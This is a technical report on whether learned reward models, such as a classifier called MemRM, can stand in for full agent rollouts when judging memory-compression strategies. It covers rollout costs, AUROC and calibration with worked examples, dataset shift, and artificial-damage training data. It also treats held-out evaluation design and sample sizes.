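# Can a learned reward model replace running the agent? Transfer to unseen memory strategies and domains

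## What a reward model stands in for when agents are evaluated

An LLM agent is a large language model that works through a task step by step. It issues an action, such as a shell command or a click, receives the result, and picks the next action. Researchers evaluate such agents mostly by running them. A coding agent, for instance, gets a copy of a software repository with a known bug, and when it stops, automatic tests check whether the bug is gone. One complete run, ending in a checked outcome, is called a rollout. Rollouts are slow and cost money, so some research groups train a classifier on recordings of earlier rollouts and use its score in place of a new rollout. Papers call these classifiers reward models, critics, verifiers or failure predictors; this report calls them all learned evaluators. It is an open question how well their scores hold up on cases unlike the recordings. A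 team that wants a cheap evaluator usually wants it for something new, such as an untried way of managing the agent's memory, and the recordings contain no examples of that.

### What a rollout costs

*MemGym* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how agents manage memory over long tasks, reports the cost of running Claude Sonnet 4.5 at list price, which was $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

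| Environment | What the agent does | Cost of one rollout |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | repairs bugs in Python repositories | $2.10 |
| WebArena-Infinity, hard tasks | operates web applications | $1.50 |
| τ²-bench | serves a customer in dialogue, using tools | $0.40 |
| MemGym-DR | searches scientific literature over many turns | $0.15 |

A hundred rollouts in each environment cost about $420. Comparing five ways of managing memory, with three random seeds for each, takes fifteen such sweeps and costs $6,300. That covers one comparison with one model, and changing a prompt afterwards means paying again. Other benchmarks cost more per pass. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single pass over the 500 coding tasks of SWE-bench Verified cost between $715 and $935 in June 2026, depending on the model, and a pass over its multimodal version up to $2,270. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026),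 which tests agents that operate a desktop computer, runs each model only once, which it attributes partly to costs of up to thousands of dollars per model.

Most of the money is spent on processing the same history again. *CoACT* (2026) explains that coding agents send the full history back to the model at every step, so each step costs more than the one before. The median SWE-Gym run in MemGym took 55 turns and 700,000 input tokens in total. At $3 per million, those tokens account for the $2.10.

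### A coding agent whose context fills up

Shi and colleagues describe a public run in which the agent had to fix a utility that returned file paths with backslashes where the documentation specified forward slashes. By step 20 it had written a script that reproduced the bug, and at step 23 it changed one line of source code. It kept testing until step 45, and the final patch solved the task. The trajectory is the record of those 45 actions and the environment's responses.

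Now suppose the same agent has a history limit of 100 messages or 32,000 tokens, whichever comes first, as in MemGym's main experiments, and long file listings push it past 32,000 tokens just after step 20. What happens next depends on its memory strategy, the rule by which it shortens, summarises, masks or retrieves its past context. A summarising strategy keeps the opening and most recent messages and replaces those in between with a summary written by a language model. A structured strategy has the model fill in a form instead; MemGym's form for coding has 17 fields, including files inspected, test results and rejected approaches. Observation masking, which *The Complexity Trap* (2025) compares with summarising, keeps all the agent's thoughts and actions but blanks out old outputs from the environment. Retrieval strategies store notes outside the context and look them up when needed.

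A compression event occurs when a shorter context replaces the agent's existing one. If the shorter context still holds the name of the faulty file, the agent will probably make the same edit at step 23, and the event is labelled SAFE because the agent's behaviour or success is preserved. If the summary omits the file name or gives a wrong one, the agent may patch the wrong function, and the event is labelled HARMFUL. The sure way to find out is to let the agent continue from the compressed context and run the tests, which takes about ten minutes for a coding task.

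MemRM, the reward model that Xu and colleagues trained on recorded coding trajectories, takes the context before compression, the compressed version, and the agent's proposed next action as text. In under a second, it estimates the probability that the compression leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged. EarlyEval uses a pair of decision-tree classifiers, which take several hundred features of an unfinished run (such as how many edits the agent has made, which errors occurred, and how often it has repeated itself) and return one confidence for success and one for failure. The small decision models in *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) receive a web agent's goal and its list of steps, with the agent's reasoning cut to 400 characters per step. None of these learned evaluators opens the repository or the browser. They rely on text and on patterns in past outcomes, and a new memory strategy can change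 both.

### One score, three jobs

A score of this kind may be used to decide whether the agent should keep the summary from a single compression event or go back to the full context. It may also be used to rank several runs of the same task, for example to choose the best of five patches to submit. Or it may be used to rank whole strategies or agents by their average over hundreds of tasks, as a benchmark does. A score that works for one of these uses may not work for another.

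Even a perfect judge of individual compression events could be of little use for predicting which of two runs will pass the tests. On the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, the median dialogue in MemGym went through 18 compressions. If each had an independent 0.98 probability of being harmless, only about 70% of such dialogues would avoid a harmful one. Runs also fail for reasons unrelated to memory. Xu and colleagues found no coding task that an agent failed without a memory strategy and solved with one; the tasks were too hard for the model.

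Ranking runs of one task also differs from ranking runs across many tasks. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, show this with a score computed only from how often other models fail an issue. The score ranks the failed run above the successful one in 92% of all pairs, but in exactly half of the pairs from the same issue. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, conclude that such a score helps decide where to spend computation, but not whether to stop a run in progress.

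When an evaluator compares whole strategies, the distribution of its errors matters as much as their number. Suppose strategy A solves 60 of 100 bugs and strategy B solves 50. An evaluator that mistakes 15 of B's failures for successes, and makes no other errors, is right about 185 of the 200 runs but ranks B first, 65 to 60. Another evaluator gets a random 30% of all verdicts wrong. On average it gives A 54 and B 50, which is the right order, although showing a four-point gap reliably would take far more than 100 runs per strategy. Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) make this argument in general form in *JuStRank* and test it on 48 automatic judges of chat systems. The judges that were better at assessing single responses were not always better at ranking systems, though differences in prompting may explain part of that. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), the median judge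 of five agreed only weakly with human votes on single comparisons (0.217, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). Yet the rank correlations between the judges' orderings of nine systems and the human ordering ranged from 0.167 to 0.889.

Some evidence points the other way. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared 30 judges of phone-operating agents and found that judges that were more accurate on single runs also tended to rank the agents more accurately (correlation about 0.9). EarlyEval reproduced the order of 16 coding agents almost exactly (rank correlation 0.991), but it stopped only about 35% of the runs early, so most of the outcomes behind that ranking were observed rather than predicted.

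Rankings are least reliable among agents of similar strength. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* that automatic rankings of chat models are good overall but degrade quickly when the models are similarly strong. In *GAUGE* (2026), two frontier models ranked 25 customer-service agents well overall (correlations of 0.84 or more with a checkable reward), but both gave the top three places to GPT agents that ranked much lower by the reward. Memory strategies tend to perform similarly. On MemGym's coding tasks, summarising changed the share of solved tasks by 0, −1.0 and −3.2 percentage points for the three models that Xu and colleagues tested.

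### Ranking and calibration, worked by hand

The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the share of all pairs of one positive and one negative example in which the positive one has the higher score, with a tie counting half. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5, while a value below 0.5 means that negative examples tend to score higher than positive ones. The best decision model in *To Jev or Not to Jev* reached an AUROC of 0.921 on 292 web trajectories.

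Here are six invented compression events, each scored by three invented evaluators. SAFE is the positive label, and each score is meant as the probability that the event is SAFE.

| Event | True label | Evaluator P | Evaluator Q | Evaluator R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SAFE | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 2 | SAFE | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 3 | HARMFUL | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| 4 | SAFE | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
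| 5 | HARMFUL | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 6 | HARMFUL | 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| AUROC | | 0.889 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| ECE | | 0.083 | 0.485 | 0.000 |

Pairing each of the three SAFE events with each of the three HARMFUL events gives nine pairs. Evaluator P ranks eight of them correctly, so its AUROC is 8/9. Its one error is scoring event 3 above event 4. Evaluator Q ranks all nine correctly, so its AUROC is 1.

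Calibration is a separate property: among events with a score near 0.8, about 80% should turn out SAFE. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from that. One sorts the predictions into bins, takes the gap in each bin between the average predicted probability and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |p_b − f_b|

where n_b is the number of examples in bin b, n the total, p_b the average prediction and f_b the observed share of SAFE. With two bins of three events, P's upper bin has an average prediction of 0.80 and an observed share of 2/3, a gap of 0.133. Its lower bin has 0.30 against 1/3, a gap of 0.033. The ECE is the mean of the two, 0.083.

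Q ranks perfectly, but its probabilities are badly wrong. Its lower bin predicts 0.95 on average, yet none of those events is SAFE. An agent that keeps every compression scoring above 0.5 would keep all six. AUROC doesn't detect this problem because it stays the same under any rescaling that preserves the order, as Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026) point out in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*. They also note the opposite case, in which calibration error is zero but the scores are useless for choosing. R is an example, since it always predicts 0.50, so all its predictions fall in one bin, and half of the events are SAFE. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome, penalises both faults. It is 0.125 for P, 0.25 for R and 0.45 for Q, so Q does worse than R on this measure despite ranking perfectly.

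ECE figures from different papers may not be directly comparable, because the calculation varies. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), the usual reference, divides the score range into bins of equal width and compares the model's confidence in its chosen class with its accuracy. MemGym uses bins with equal numbers of events and compares predicted with observed rates of SAFE. The choice of bins alone can change the result. For example, splitting P's scores at 0.5 into two bins of equal width lowers its error from 0.083 to 0.05.

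A cohort is a group of examples from one source, such as one memory strategy with one setting on one application. One cohort in MemGym contains 30 compression events from a web application called Linear, under a summarising strategy that compresses at 15 messages. MemRM's AUROC on this cohort was 0.27, worse than guessing. The base rate is the share of examples in a cohort that carry a given label. In MemRM's labelled corpus, the base rate of SAFE is 12.2%. Accuracy is a poor measure on such data because a program that always answered HARMFUL would be right 87.8% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.5.

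### When new data differ from the training data

Statisticians sort such differences by what changes and what stays put; *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) gives the common scheme.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, but the probability of each outcome given an input stays the same. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, gives the example of a classifier that is trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then tested on cartoons. An evaluator of agents would face the same kind of shift if it were trained on prose summaries and then given the 17-field form, since losing a file name does the same damage in either format.

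Under prior probability shift, or label shift, the base rate of SAFE events changes, but the characteristics of events within each class stay the same. MemRM's SAFE rate is only 12.2% because its makers deliberately damaged summaries to produce HARMFUL examples. A careful summariser in ordinary use might well produce mostly SAFE examples.

Concept shift changes the relation between input and outcome. For example, a summary might omit the list of items the agent has already handled. In a code repository this is often harmless, because the edits are in the files, where the agent can reread them. In a webmail application the same omission can ruin the task, because, as Xu and colleagues observe, the page may not show which messages the agent has already handled.

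Rescaling the scores can fully correct only for a change in base rate. If the evaluator's probabilities were calibrated on the old data, the correction multiplies the odds of each score by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old. For example, if SAFE made up 20% of the training data (odds of 1 to 4) and makes up 50% of the new data (odds of 1 to 1), the factor is 4 and a score of 0.5 becomes 0.8. Rescaling doesn't change the order of scores within the cohort, so the AUROC stays the same.

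Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct probabilities for each input do not. A perfect evaluator would therefore need no correction, but *Shift Happens* (2021) warns that real classifiers can do worse on such data. If an unfamiliar format only inflates every score, rescaling can bring the scores back down. If the format also changes their ranking, the evaluator needs retraining on reweighted or new examples, because applying an increasing function to the scores leaves their order unchanged.

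Concept shift has no general correction. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls it the hardest type for any model that learns from examples, because the training data contain no information about the change. A complete reversal is easier to correct than other concept shifts. On the Linear cohort, reversing MemRM's scores raises the AUROC from 0.27 to 0.73, but Xu and colleagues knew to reverse them only because they had labels for those 30 events.

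## Training a classifier to judge memory compression without running the agent

To train MemRM, Xu and colleagues recorded Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B working on 500 SWE-Gym bug-fixing tasks from 11 Python repositories. They built 18,637 labelled compression events from these recordings.

### From a recorded run to a labelled example

To create each example, a program replays the agent's recorded commands in a fresh copy of the repository until the first step at which the memory strategy would compress the context. The replay needs no model calls. The strategy then writes its summary, and a live agent continues from the shorter context with the repository unchanged. Runs that never grow long enough to trigger compression are excluded.

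MemRM's input for such an event contains a short task description, the two versions of the context, and the proposed next action. The median input is 22,000 tokens long. The agent proposes its action after reading the compressed version. The input does not include the action the agent would have chosen with its full context, so the classifier has to infer from the older messages whether the proposed action still fits. For example, if those messages show that the agent has just found the faulty line, but it proposes searching the whole repository, the summary has probably lost the location.

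The labels come from three sources. The first is whether the agent solved the task in the parent run. This label is coarse because all the compressions in a run share it. The second is counterfactual replay, in which the researchers damage the compressed context, query the agent's model again, and check whether its next action changes. One version of this check uses text alone and takes little compute. A more careful version checks the action against a snapshot of the repository saved at the compression event, which avoids rerunning the earlier steps. The third source is a language model that reads what the compression discarded and judges whether the agent needed it.

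### "Behaviour unchanged" and "task still solvable"

Xu and colleagues define the SAFE label in two ways. In their main text and on their project page, MemRM estimates whether a compression preserves the agent's behaviour. In their training appendix, SAFE means that the task is still solvable. An event can meet either definition without meeting the other.

An agent that loses its note of a test result may behave differently but still solve the task, for example by running the test again and then fixing the bug. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAct-Bench*, measured how often agents recover from such losses. They took 200 tasks that an agent had solved three times out of three and stopped a successful run a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. One of twelve language models compressed the history to about a tenth of its length, and the agent had to finish with no more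 actions than the original run had left. It succeeded in 56.7% of cases on average, and in 68.5% with the best summariser. On the 96 coding tasks, the average was about 74%. With no history, only the repository as the earlier steps had left it, the agent still solved 58% to 72% of the coding tasks, depending on the stopping point. An agent can therefore finish a coding task even when the summary omits a great deal.

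The next action can also change for reasons unrelated to compression. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that identical runs diverge even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make a model's output repeatable. With Qwen3-32B, the median pair of runs diverged at the 32nd token. In one case, two runs shared their first 93 tokens, then one patched the wrong place and failed while the other solved the task. Counterfactual replay would need a control for this, such as querying the model twice on the undamaged context and counting how often the action changes.

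It is also hard to show that any single action decided the outcome. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, replayed 1,901 continuations from 190 points in runs where an agent had to find the files relevant to a bug. None of the 190 estimated effects on the outcome was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Eight replays per point are too few to detect small effects reliably, so such effects may well exist. But a label based on a changed action assumes that the change affects the outcome, which is hard to detect even with hours of replay.

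The opposite error occurs when the next action stays the same but the damage appears later. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tracked when faulty summaries first affected an agent's behaviour. In web research, 97% of the errors appeared at the first step after compression. In coding, only 60% did, rising to 88% by the third step and 96% by the sixth. A label that compares only the next action would therefore miss about 40% of these coding errors. "Task still solvable" is the more useful definition for choosing a memory strategy, but checking it requires the rollouts that MemRM is meant to replace.

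### Six ways to damage a summary

Most of the HARMFUL examples are artificial. Xu and colleagues made them by applying six operations to 846 distinct pairs of a task and a compression point, and to runs that contained several compressions.

| Operation | Effect on the compressed context |
|---|---|
| Blanking | replaces half of the summary's tokens with noise or blanks |
| Random dropping | removes a fifth of the summary's sentences |
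| Path deletion | removes file paths from the fields of a structured summary |
| Redaction | removes key names and values that the agent uses later in the run |
| False facts | inserts plausible errors, such as a wrong file name or test result |
| Truncation | removes the ten most recent messages |

Here is an invented summary for the bug with the backslashes, with two of the operations applied to it.

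| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | The script repro.py shows that clean() in utils/paths.py returns backslashes. 11 of 12 tests pass. Next: edit the return line of clean(). |
| Redaction | The script ___ shows that ___ in ___ returns backslashes. 11 of 12 tests pass. Next: edit the return line of ___. |
| False facts | The script repro.py shows that clean() in utils/strings.py returns backslashes. All 12 tests pass. Next: edit the return line of clean(). |

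A reader can see that the redacted version is damaged without knowing anything about the task. The version with false facts reads normally, and a reader can find the errors only by comparing it with the earlier context. MemRM's input includes that context, so the classifier could in principle make the comparison.

How a damaged copy gets its label is less clear. In the main text, Xu and colleagues base the label on whether the model's action changes when they query it again. In their description of the six operations, they count every damaged copy of a SAFE event as HARMFUL. On the latter reading, some copies would be labeled HARMFUL even though the damage didn't matter, because removing a fifth of the sentences at random will sometimes remove nothing that the agent needs.

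The corpus has 16,357 HARMFUL events (87.8%) and 2,280 SAFE ones. The HARMFUL share is close to the 85.7% that six damaged copies per intact event would give. About three quarters of the coding tasks remained solvable with the real summaries in CompAct-Bench.

Xu and colleagues trained on 15,630 events and set aside the other 3,007 for evaluation, splitting the corpus so that no repository appears in both sets. Bugs in the same project share file names, test commands and coding style, so a classifier tested on a project it was trained on could score well by memorizing those details.

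### The model and its loss

MemRM is a version of Qwen3-1.7B, an open-weight language model with 1.7 billion parameters. Xu and colleagues adapted it with QLoRA, which stores the original weights in 4-bit precision, keeps them fixed, and trains only small additional matrices, about 26 megabytes in total. The model outputs a single token, Y for SAFE or N for HARMFUL, and the probability of Y is the score.

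The training loss is a class-weighted cross-entropy on that one token:

L = −E[ w_y · log p(y | c) ]

where c is the input text, y the correct label, p(y | c) the probability that the model gives to it, and w_y the weight of the label's class. Without weights, the model could reach a fairly low loss by leaning towards HARMFUL on everything. The usual balancing formula divides the number of examples by twice the size of the class. For the whole corpus this gives 18,637 / (2 × 16,357) = 0.57 for HARMFUL and 18,637 / (2 × 2,280) = 4.09 for SAFE, which Xu and colleagues capped at 3.0. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.6, the unweighted loss is 0.51. With the weights it becomes 1.53 for a SAFE event and 0.29 for a HARMFUL one.

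Training ran for 600 steps of 32 examples each, a little more than one pass through the data, and took about three hours on eight GPUs. Xu and colleagues then set a decision threshold, counting a compression as SAFE only if it scored above 0.88. They required a precision of at least 0.80 for SAFE, meaning at least four in five accepted compressions had to be truly SAFE, and an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of at least 0.90 for HARMFUL.

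On the 3,007 evaluation events, MemRM reached an AUROC of 0.985 and an expected calibration error of 0.009. Its accuracy at the threshold was 0.972, compared with about 0.88 for always answering HARMFUL. Its F1 score was 0.987 for HARMFUL and 0.861 for SAFE.

### Harmful compression or artificial damage?

The split by repository rules out one shortcut, but the classifier may still have learned to recognise the damage itself, because the evaluation events contain the same six kinds of damage as the training events. A summary with half its tokens blanked, for example, is easy to spot without knowing what the agent needs. This is an inference from how Xu and colleagues built the data, and they report no experiment that tests it. The training curve is consistent with it, since AUROC levelled off after about 200 steps (some 6,400 examples), which suggests a signal that is easy to learn.

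The closest evidence comes from a related problem, finding the step where an agent's run went wrong. Several benchmarks for this task insert errors into recorded runs. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple word-based classifier that reads each step without seeing the rest of the run. It found the inserted error in all 311 runs of one agent system and in 95% of 3,276 runs of another. Language models fine-tuned on the first system's labels did equally well, 41 percentage points ahead of GPT-4.1. But in the first system's runs, the agent's written reasoning always stopped at the inserted error. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, the fine-tuned models lost between 31 and 99 points, while models without fine-tuning lost at most 9.

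Xu and Gao also compared inserted errors with natural ones. On the AFTraj benchmark, a word-based classifier located 65.7% of the inserted errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 located 48.1% and 54.5%. Part of the classifier's gap may come from differences in the tasks, because all the coding errors in the test set were inserted and most of the natural errors came from other tasks. Among the 68 failures in agentic tasks, the classifier's gap shrank to 12.5 points and was no longer statistically clear.

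A model does not necessarily rely on a visible artefact, though. Xin (2026), in *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, studied multiple-choice training data in which people had written the correct answers and a language model the wrong ones. A model trained on these data exploited the difference no more than one trained on a paraphrased control set (0.021 against 0.027). But the artefact was faint, since a classifier using surface statistics detected it with an AUROC of only 0.562. Blanked tokens or missing messages should be far easier to detect.

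A direct test of this inference would be to train six versions of MemRM, each without examples of one damaging operation, and measure how well each version separates the missing kind of damage from SAFE events in unfamiliar repositories. If AUROC stays near 0.985, the classifier has learned something about lost information that goes beyond the individual operations. If it falls towards 0.5, the original result depended on having trained on examples of that kind of damage. At three hours per version, the test would take less than a day on the same eight GPUs. Some operations overlap, since redaction and path deletion both remove file names, so it would also make sense to hold out related operations together. It would also be useful to include edits that look damaging but don't affect the agent's performance, such as blanking out filler words, because a classifier that marks these summaries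 HARMFUL is responding to their appearance.

Even a good result on that test would measure detection of artificial damage, and real summaries go wrong in partly different ways. Several of the six operations imitate omissions, which made up about 90% of the failures in Slipstream. Other real errors are subtler. In one Slipstream coding run, the agent had to remove calls to a function from one file and keep them in another, but the summary included an instruction to remove the function everywhere. In CompAct-Bench, Chen and colleagues found that about half of the failed continuations followed a summary that presented an open hypothesis as settled. None of the six operations specifically turns a guess into a conclusion, though inserting false facts comes closest. MemRM ranked compressions at or below chance on the full sets of unfamiliar data, which would fit either a classifier that recognises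 artificial damage or a real change in what makes a compression harmful.

### A classifier trained on natural successes and failures

Classifiers of whole runs avoid the problem of artificial damage, because agents produce plenty of successes and failures on their own. In *SWE-CRITIX*, Hu and Chong (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to read a coding trajectory and decide whether the agent had solved the task, using labels from unit tests. They first trained it on 10,390 trajectories with explanations that GPT-5.5 wrote after comparing a successful and a failed attempt at the same issue. They then used reinforcement learning on roughly ten times as many trajectories without explanations, with a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

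Accuracy on 43,445 held-out trajectories rose from 57% for the original model to 66% after the first stage and 78% after the second. Since 66% of these trajectories were successes, the model after the first stage was no more accurate than a program that always answered "success". The final model's advantage varies with the source of the tasks.

| Source of the tasks | Trajectories | SWE-Critix | Always "success" |
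|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 5,846 | 62% | 68% |
| SWE-rebench | 11,872 | 78% | 65% |
| SWE-smith | 25,727 | 82% | 66% |
| All | 43,445 | 78% | 66% |

On R2E-Gym the classifier does worse than always predicting success, although its verdicts still carry some information. It recognises 67% of the successes and 52% of the failures, an average of about 60%, while always predicting success gets 100% and 0%, an average of 50%. Part of the shortfall may come from the reinforcement learning data, which Hu and Chong split equally between successes and failures, while the test set has twice as many successes as failures. Hu and Chong suggest that R2E-Gym supplied too few examples. Over all three sources the model recognises 85% of the successes but only 64% of the failures, and they suspect this is because natural failures are too varied and their signs too subtle.

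The 78% is not directly comparable with MemRM's 97%, which concerns single compressions. SWE-Critix's test is also easier in one respect, because Hu and Chong held out a fifth of the issues but not whole repositories, so the classifier may have trained on other issues from the same projects. Every training and test trajectory comes from one model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, working in OpenHands, a single scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools). Hu and Chong leave other combinations of models and scaffolds to future work.

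## Choosing what to hold out, and how much data the test needs

A good score on held-out data justifies using an evaluator only on cases at least as similar to the training data as the test cases were. *Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL* (Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina, 2025) describes leakage as occurring when test examples resemble the training data more than the cases the model will meet in use do. By that standard, MemRM's split by repository suits a team that wants to judge familiar kinds of summary in a new Python project. It leaks for a team with a new memory strategy, because the training and test events come from the same strategies.

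### Seven distances from the training data

The table runs roughly from the nearest held-out data to the furthest.

| Held out | Use that a good result supports | Leak that would spoil the test |
|---|---|---|
| New runs of known tasks | Further attempts at the same tasks | The score reflects only how often each task failed in training |
| New tasks | Other bugs in the same projects | Damaged copies of one summary sit on both sides of the split |
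| New repositories | Other projects in the same language | The test set includes a fork of a training repository |
| New agent model | Models released later | The new model works on tasks from the training set |
| New scaffold | The same model run by different software | The new scaffold's log contains the test result |
| New memory strategy | An untried way of shortening the context | Artificial damage in the training data imitates the strategy |
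| New domain | Another kind of work, such as web browsing | Someone chose the threshold using labels from the new domain |

Repositories are easy to recognise. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained simple classifiers on a coding model's internal activations, and these identified the repository with an AUROC of up to 1.00. MemRM's split keeps its classifier from exploiting this, but the corpus has only 11 repositories and the evaluation set contains about a sixth of the events, so the test may cover only two or three projects.

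A fair test of a new agent model also needs new tasks. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) held out the same third of each benchmark's tasks for all three agent models. Their evaluator predicts a run's outcome by comparing it with a few labelled runs of the same task, and its training data contained no runs of the test tasks from any model. The design also isolated the benefit of training on a second model's runs, because those runs added no new tasks.

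Scaffolds are harder to isolate because developers tune them for particular models. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) tests a prompted judge on two additional scaffolds, one running Claude Opus 4.6 and the other GPT-5.3-Codex. The judge improved results on both. If it had failed, it would have been unclear whether the scaffold or the model was responsible, because both changed at once. MemGym's web test has the same weakness. It differs from the coding data in domain, scaffold and observation format, and in at least some cohorts compression starts at 10 or 15 messages instead of 100.

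Information from the end of a run can leak into a prediction about its middle. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt a published failure predictor that reads the first 25% of a run. It reached an AUROC of 0.63, but only 0.57 when it read a similar but fixed number of turns. The difference arises because the 25% cutoff depends on the run's final length, which alone predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.61. In one analysis of medical agents, Gill and colleagues dropped the last step of every run because it contained the diagnosis being graded.

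The artificial damage used in training may leak information about the supposedly unseen memory strategies. Xu and colleagues count sliding windows, which keep only a limited stretch of messages, among the strategies that MemRM never saw. Yet they describe truncation, one of their six damaging operations, as a model of a sliding window. Path deletion works on the fields of structured summaries, which they also count as unseen. This overlap could help or hurt MemRM's performance on these strategies. Truncated training examples are labeled HARMFUL, so MemRM may have learned to reject sliding windows even when they do no harm.

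*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much a random split can inflate a classifier's score. Classifiers trained on a mixture of 18 datasets to detect malicious prompts had an AUROC of 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation, but 0.912 when each dataset was held out in turn. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's source dataset 96.6% of the time. Eleven of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely benign, so recognising the source was often enough to predict the label. A reward model could learn the same shortcut from compression events if one strategy produces almost only SAFE events and another almost only HARMFUL ones.

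### One factor at a time, then two

A team that wants to know why an evaluator fails should change one factor at a time and only then two together. With three strategies and three domains, it can hold out one of each:

| | Coding | Web applications | Customer service |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prose summary** | train | train | test: new domain |
| **Structured form** | train | train | test: new domain |
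| **Observation masking** | test: new strategy | test: new strategy | test: both new |

All five test cells use the same trained classifier. *On the robustness of generalization of drug–drug interaction models* (Kpanou, Osseni and colleagues, 2021) uses the same scheme for models that predict the side effects of taking two drugs together. It tests them on pairs with one unseen drug, as when a new drug is prescribed alongside established ones, and on pairs in which both drugs are unseen. Every model tested scored lower with one unseen drug than with none, and lower still with two.

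If the evaluator ranks well in the new-strategy cells but badly in the new-domain cells, the team can use it to screen new strategies for coding and web agents, but must still run its customer-service agents to test them. If it ranks badly only in the corner cell, where both the strategy and the domain are new, it can handle either change alone but not both together.

The test cells also need tasks that the training cells never used. Otherwise the masking cell for coding would contain the same bugs as the summary cell above it. The simplest solution is to set aside a third of the tasks in each domain before training, as Gill and colleagues did, and to set aside whole repositories for coding.

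The choice to hold out customer service and masking is arbitrary, so the team should rotate the held-out pair. With three strategies and three domains, this requires nine training runs, or 27 hours if each takes as long as MemRM's. Medical researchers call this kind of rotation internal-external cross-validation. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, a reporting guideline, illustrates it with a heart-failure study covering 225 general practices and recommends examining how performance varies between clusters. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026), a text detector's AUROC varied widely depending on which of ten domains was held out. Three domains are too few to estimate such variation well. *Untapped potential of multicenter studies* warns that even with many clusters, the method does not guarantee transfer to settings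 outside the dataset.

### Logs and labels

MemGym had to leave τ²-bench out of its transfer test because the software that ran the dialogues saved neither the context at each step nor the text of the summaries, and MemRM's input can't be rebuilt without them. MemGym's recording format has fields for both, so specifying a format does not ensure that the data is saved. Repeating all 288 dialogues once would cost about $115 at the Sonnet 4.5 price. A cheaper precaution is to run one task per cell first and try to rebuild the evaluator's input from the saved files alone.

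For each compression event, the log should hold:

- the full context before compression, the compressed context, and the positions of the messages it replaced
- the agent's next action, and a snapshot of the environment or the commands needed to recreate it
- the strategy and its settings, the scaffold, and the versions of the agent model and the summarising model
- the task, the repository or application, the run, and the checked outcome

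Researchers can easily overlook which model writes the summaries. In one of MemGym's deep-research comparisons, GPT-4o mini wrote the structured summaries by mistake instead of Claude Haiku 4.5. Xu and colleagues checked the recorded settings of every comparison and excluded that result from their main figure.

Labels must mean the same thing in every cohort, or an evaluator may appear to transfer badly only because the label changed. Suppose SAFE means in the coding cohort that a compression did not change the agent's behaviour, and an evaluator detects such changes perfectly, so its AUROC is 1. In the web cohort, SAFE means that the agent completed the task. Half the compressions there change the agent's behaviour, and the agent completes 50% of the tasks after a change and 70% otherwise. The evaluator's AUROC on the web cohort is then 0.60, although it still detects changes perfectly.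 To check for this problem, the team can relabel a sample of the coding events by the web procedure. If the AUROC is also lower on the relabelled sample, the change of label explains at least part of the drop.

### How many examples a cohort needs

Even a useless evaluator will rarely score exactly 0.5 on a small cohort. If its scores carry no information and the events are independent, every ordering of the P positive and N negative events is equally likely. The AUROC then varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

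SD = √( (P + N + 1) / (12 · P · N) )

With one event of each class, the formula gives 0.5, which is right, because the AUROC can only be 0 or 1. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues use a version that combines many tasks and reduces to this one for a single task.

For a two-sided test at the 5% level to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the true AUROC must lie about 2.80 standard deviations from 0.5. This is the sum of 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84, which raises the power to 80%.

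| SAFE | HARMFUL | SD at chance | Lowest AUROC detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 | 132 | 0.036 | 0.60 |
| 22 | 22 | 0.088 | 0.75 |
| 12 | 88 | 0.089 | 0.75 |
| 11 | 11 | 0.126 | 0.85 |
| 21 | 1 | 0.30 | none |

Detecting an AUROC of 0.75 therefore takes about 22 examples of each class, or 44 events in total. Class imbalance raises that total to 100 for the same precision when 12% of events are SAFE, which is roughly MemRM's base rate.

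In the last row, all 21 comparisons involve the same HARMFUL event. An evaluator that guesses at random has a 1 in 22 chance of giving that event the lowest score, which produces a perfect AUROC of 1. Two of MemGym's structured-memory cohorts are together just as imbalanced, with only 2 HARMFUL events out of 44. Across those 44 events, the AUROC from random guessing has a standard deviation of 0.21.

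### Several events from one task

The formula assumes independent events, but compression events from one task share a bug, a repository and often a run, so an evaluator that misjudges one will probably misjudge the others. MemRM's corpus is an extreme case, since most of its events are damaged copies of other events.

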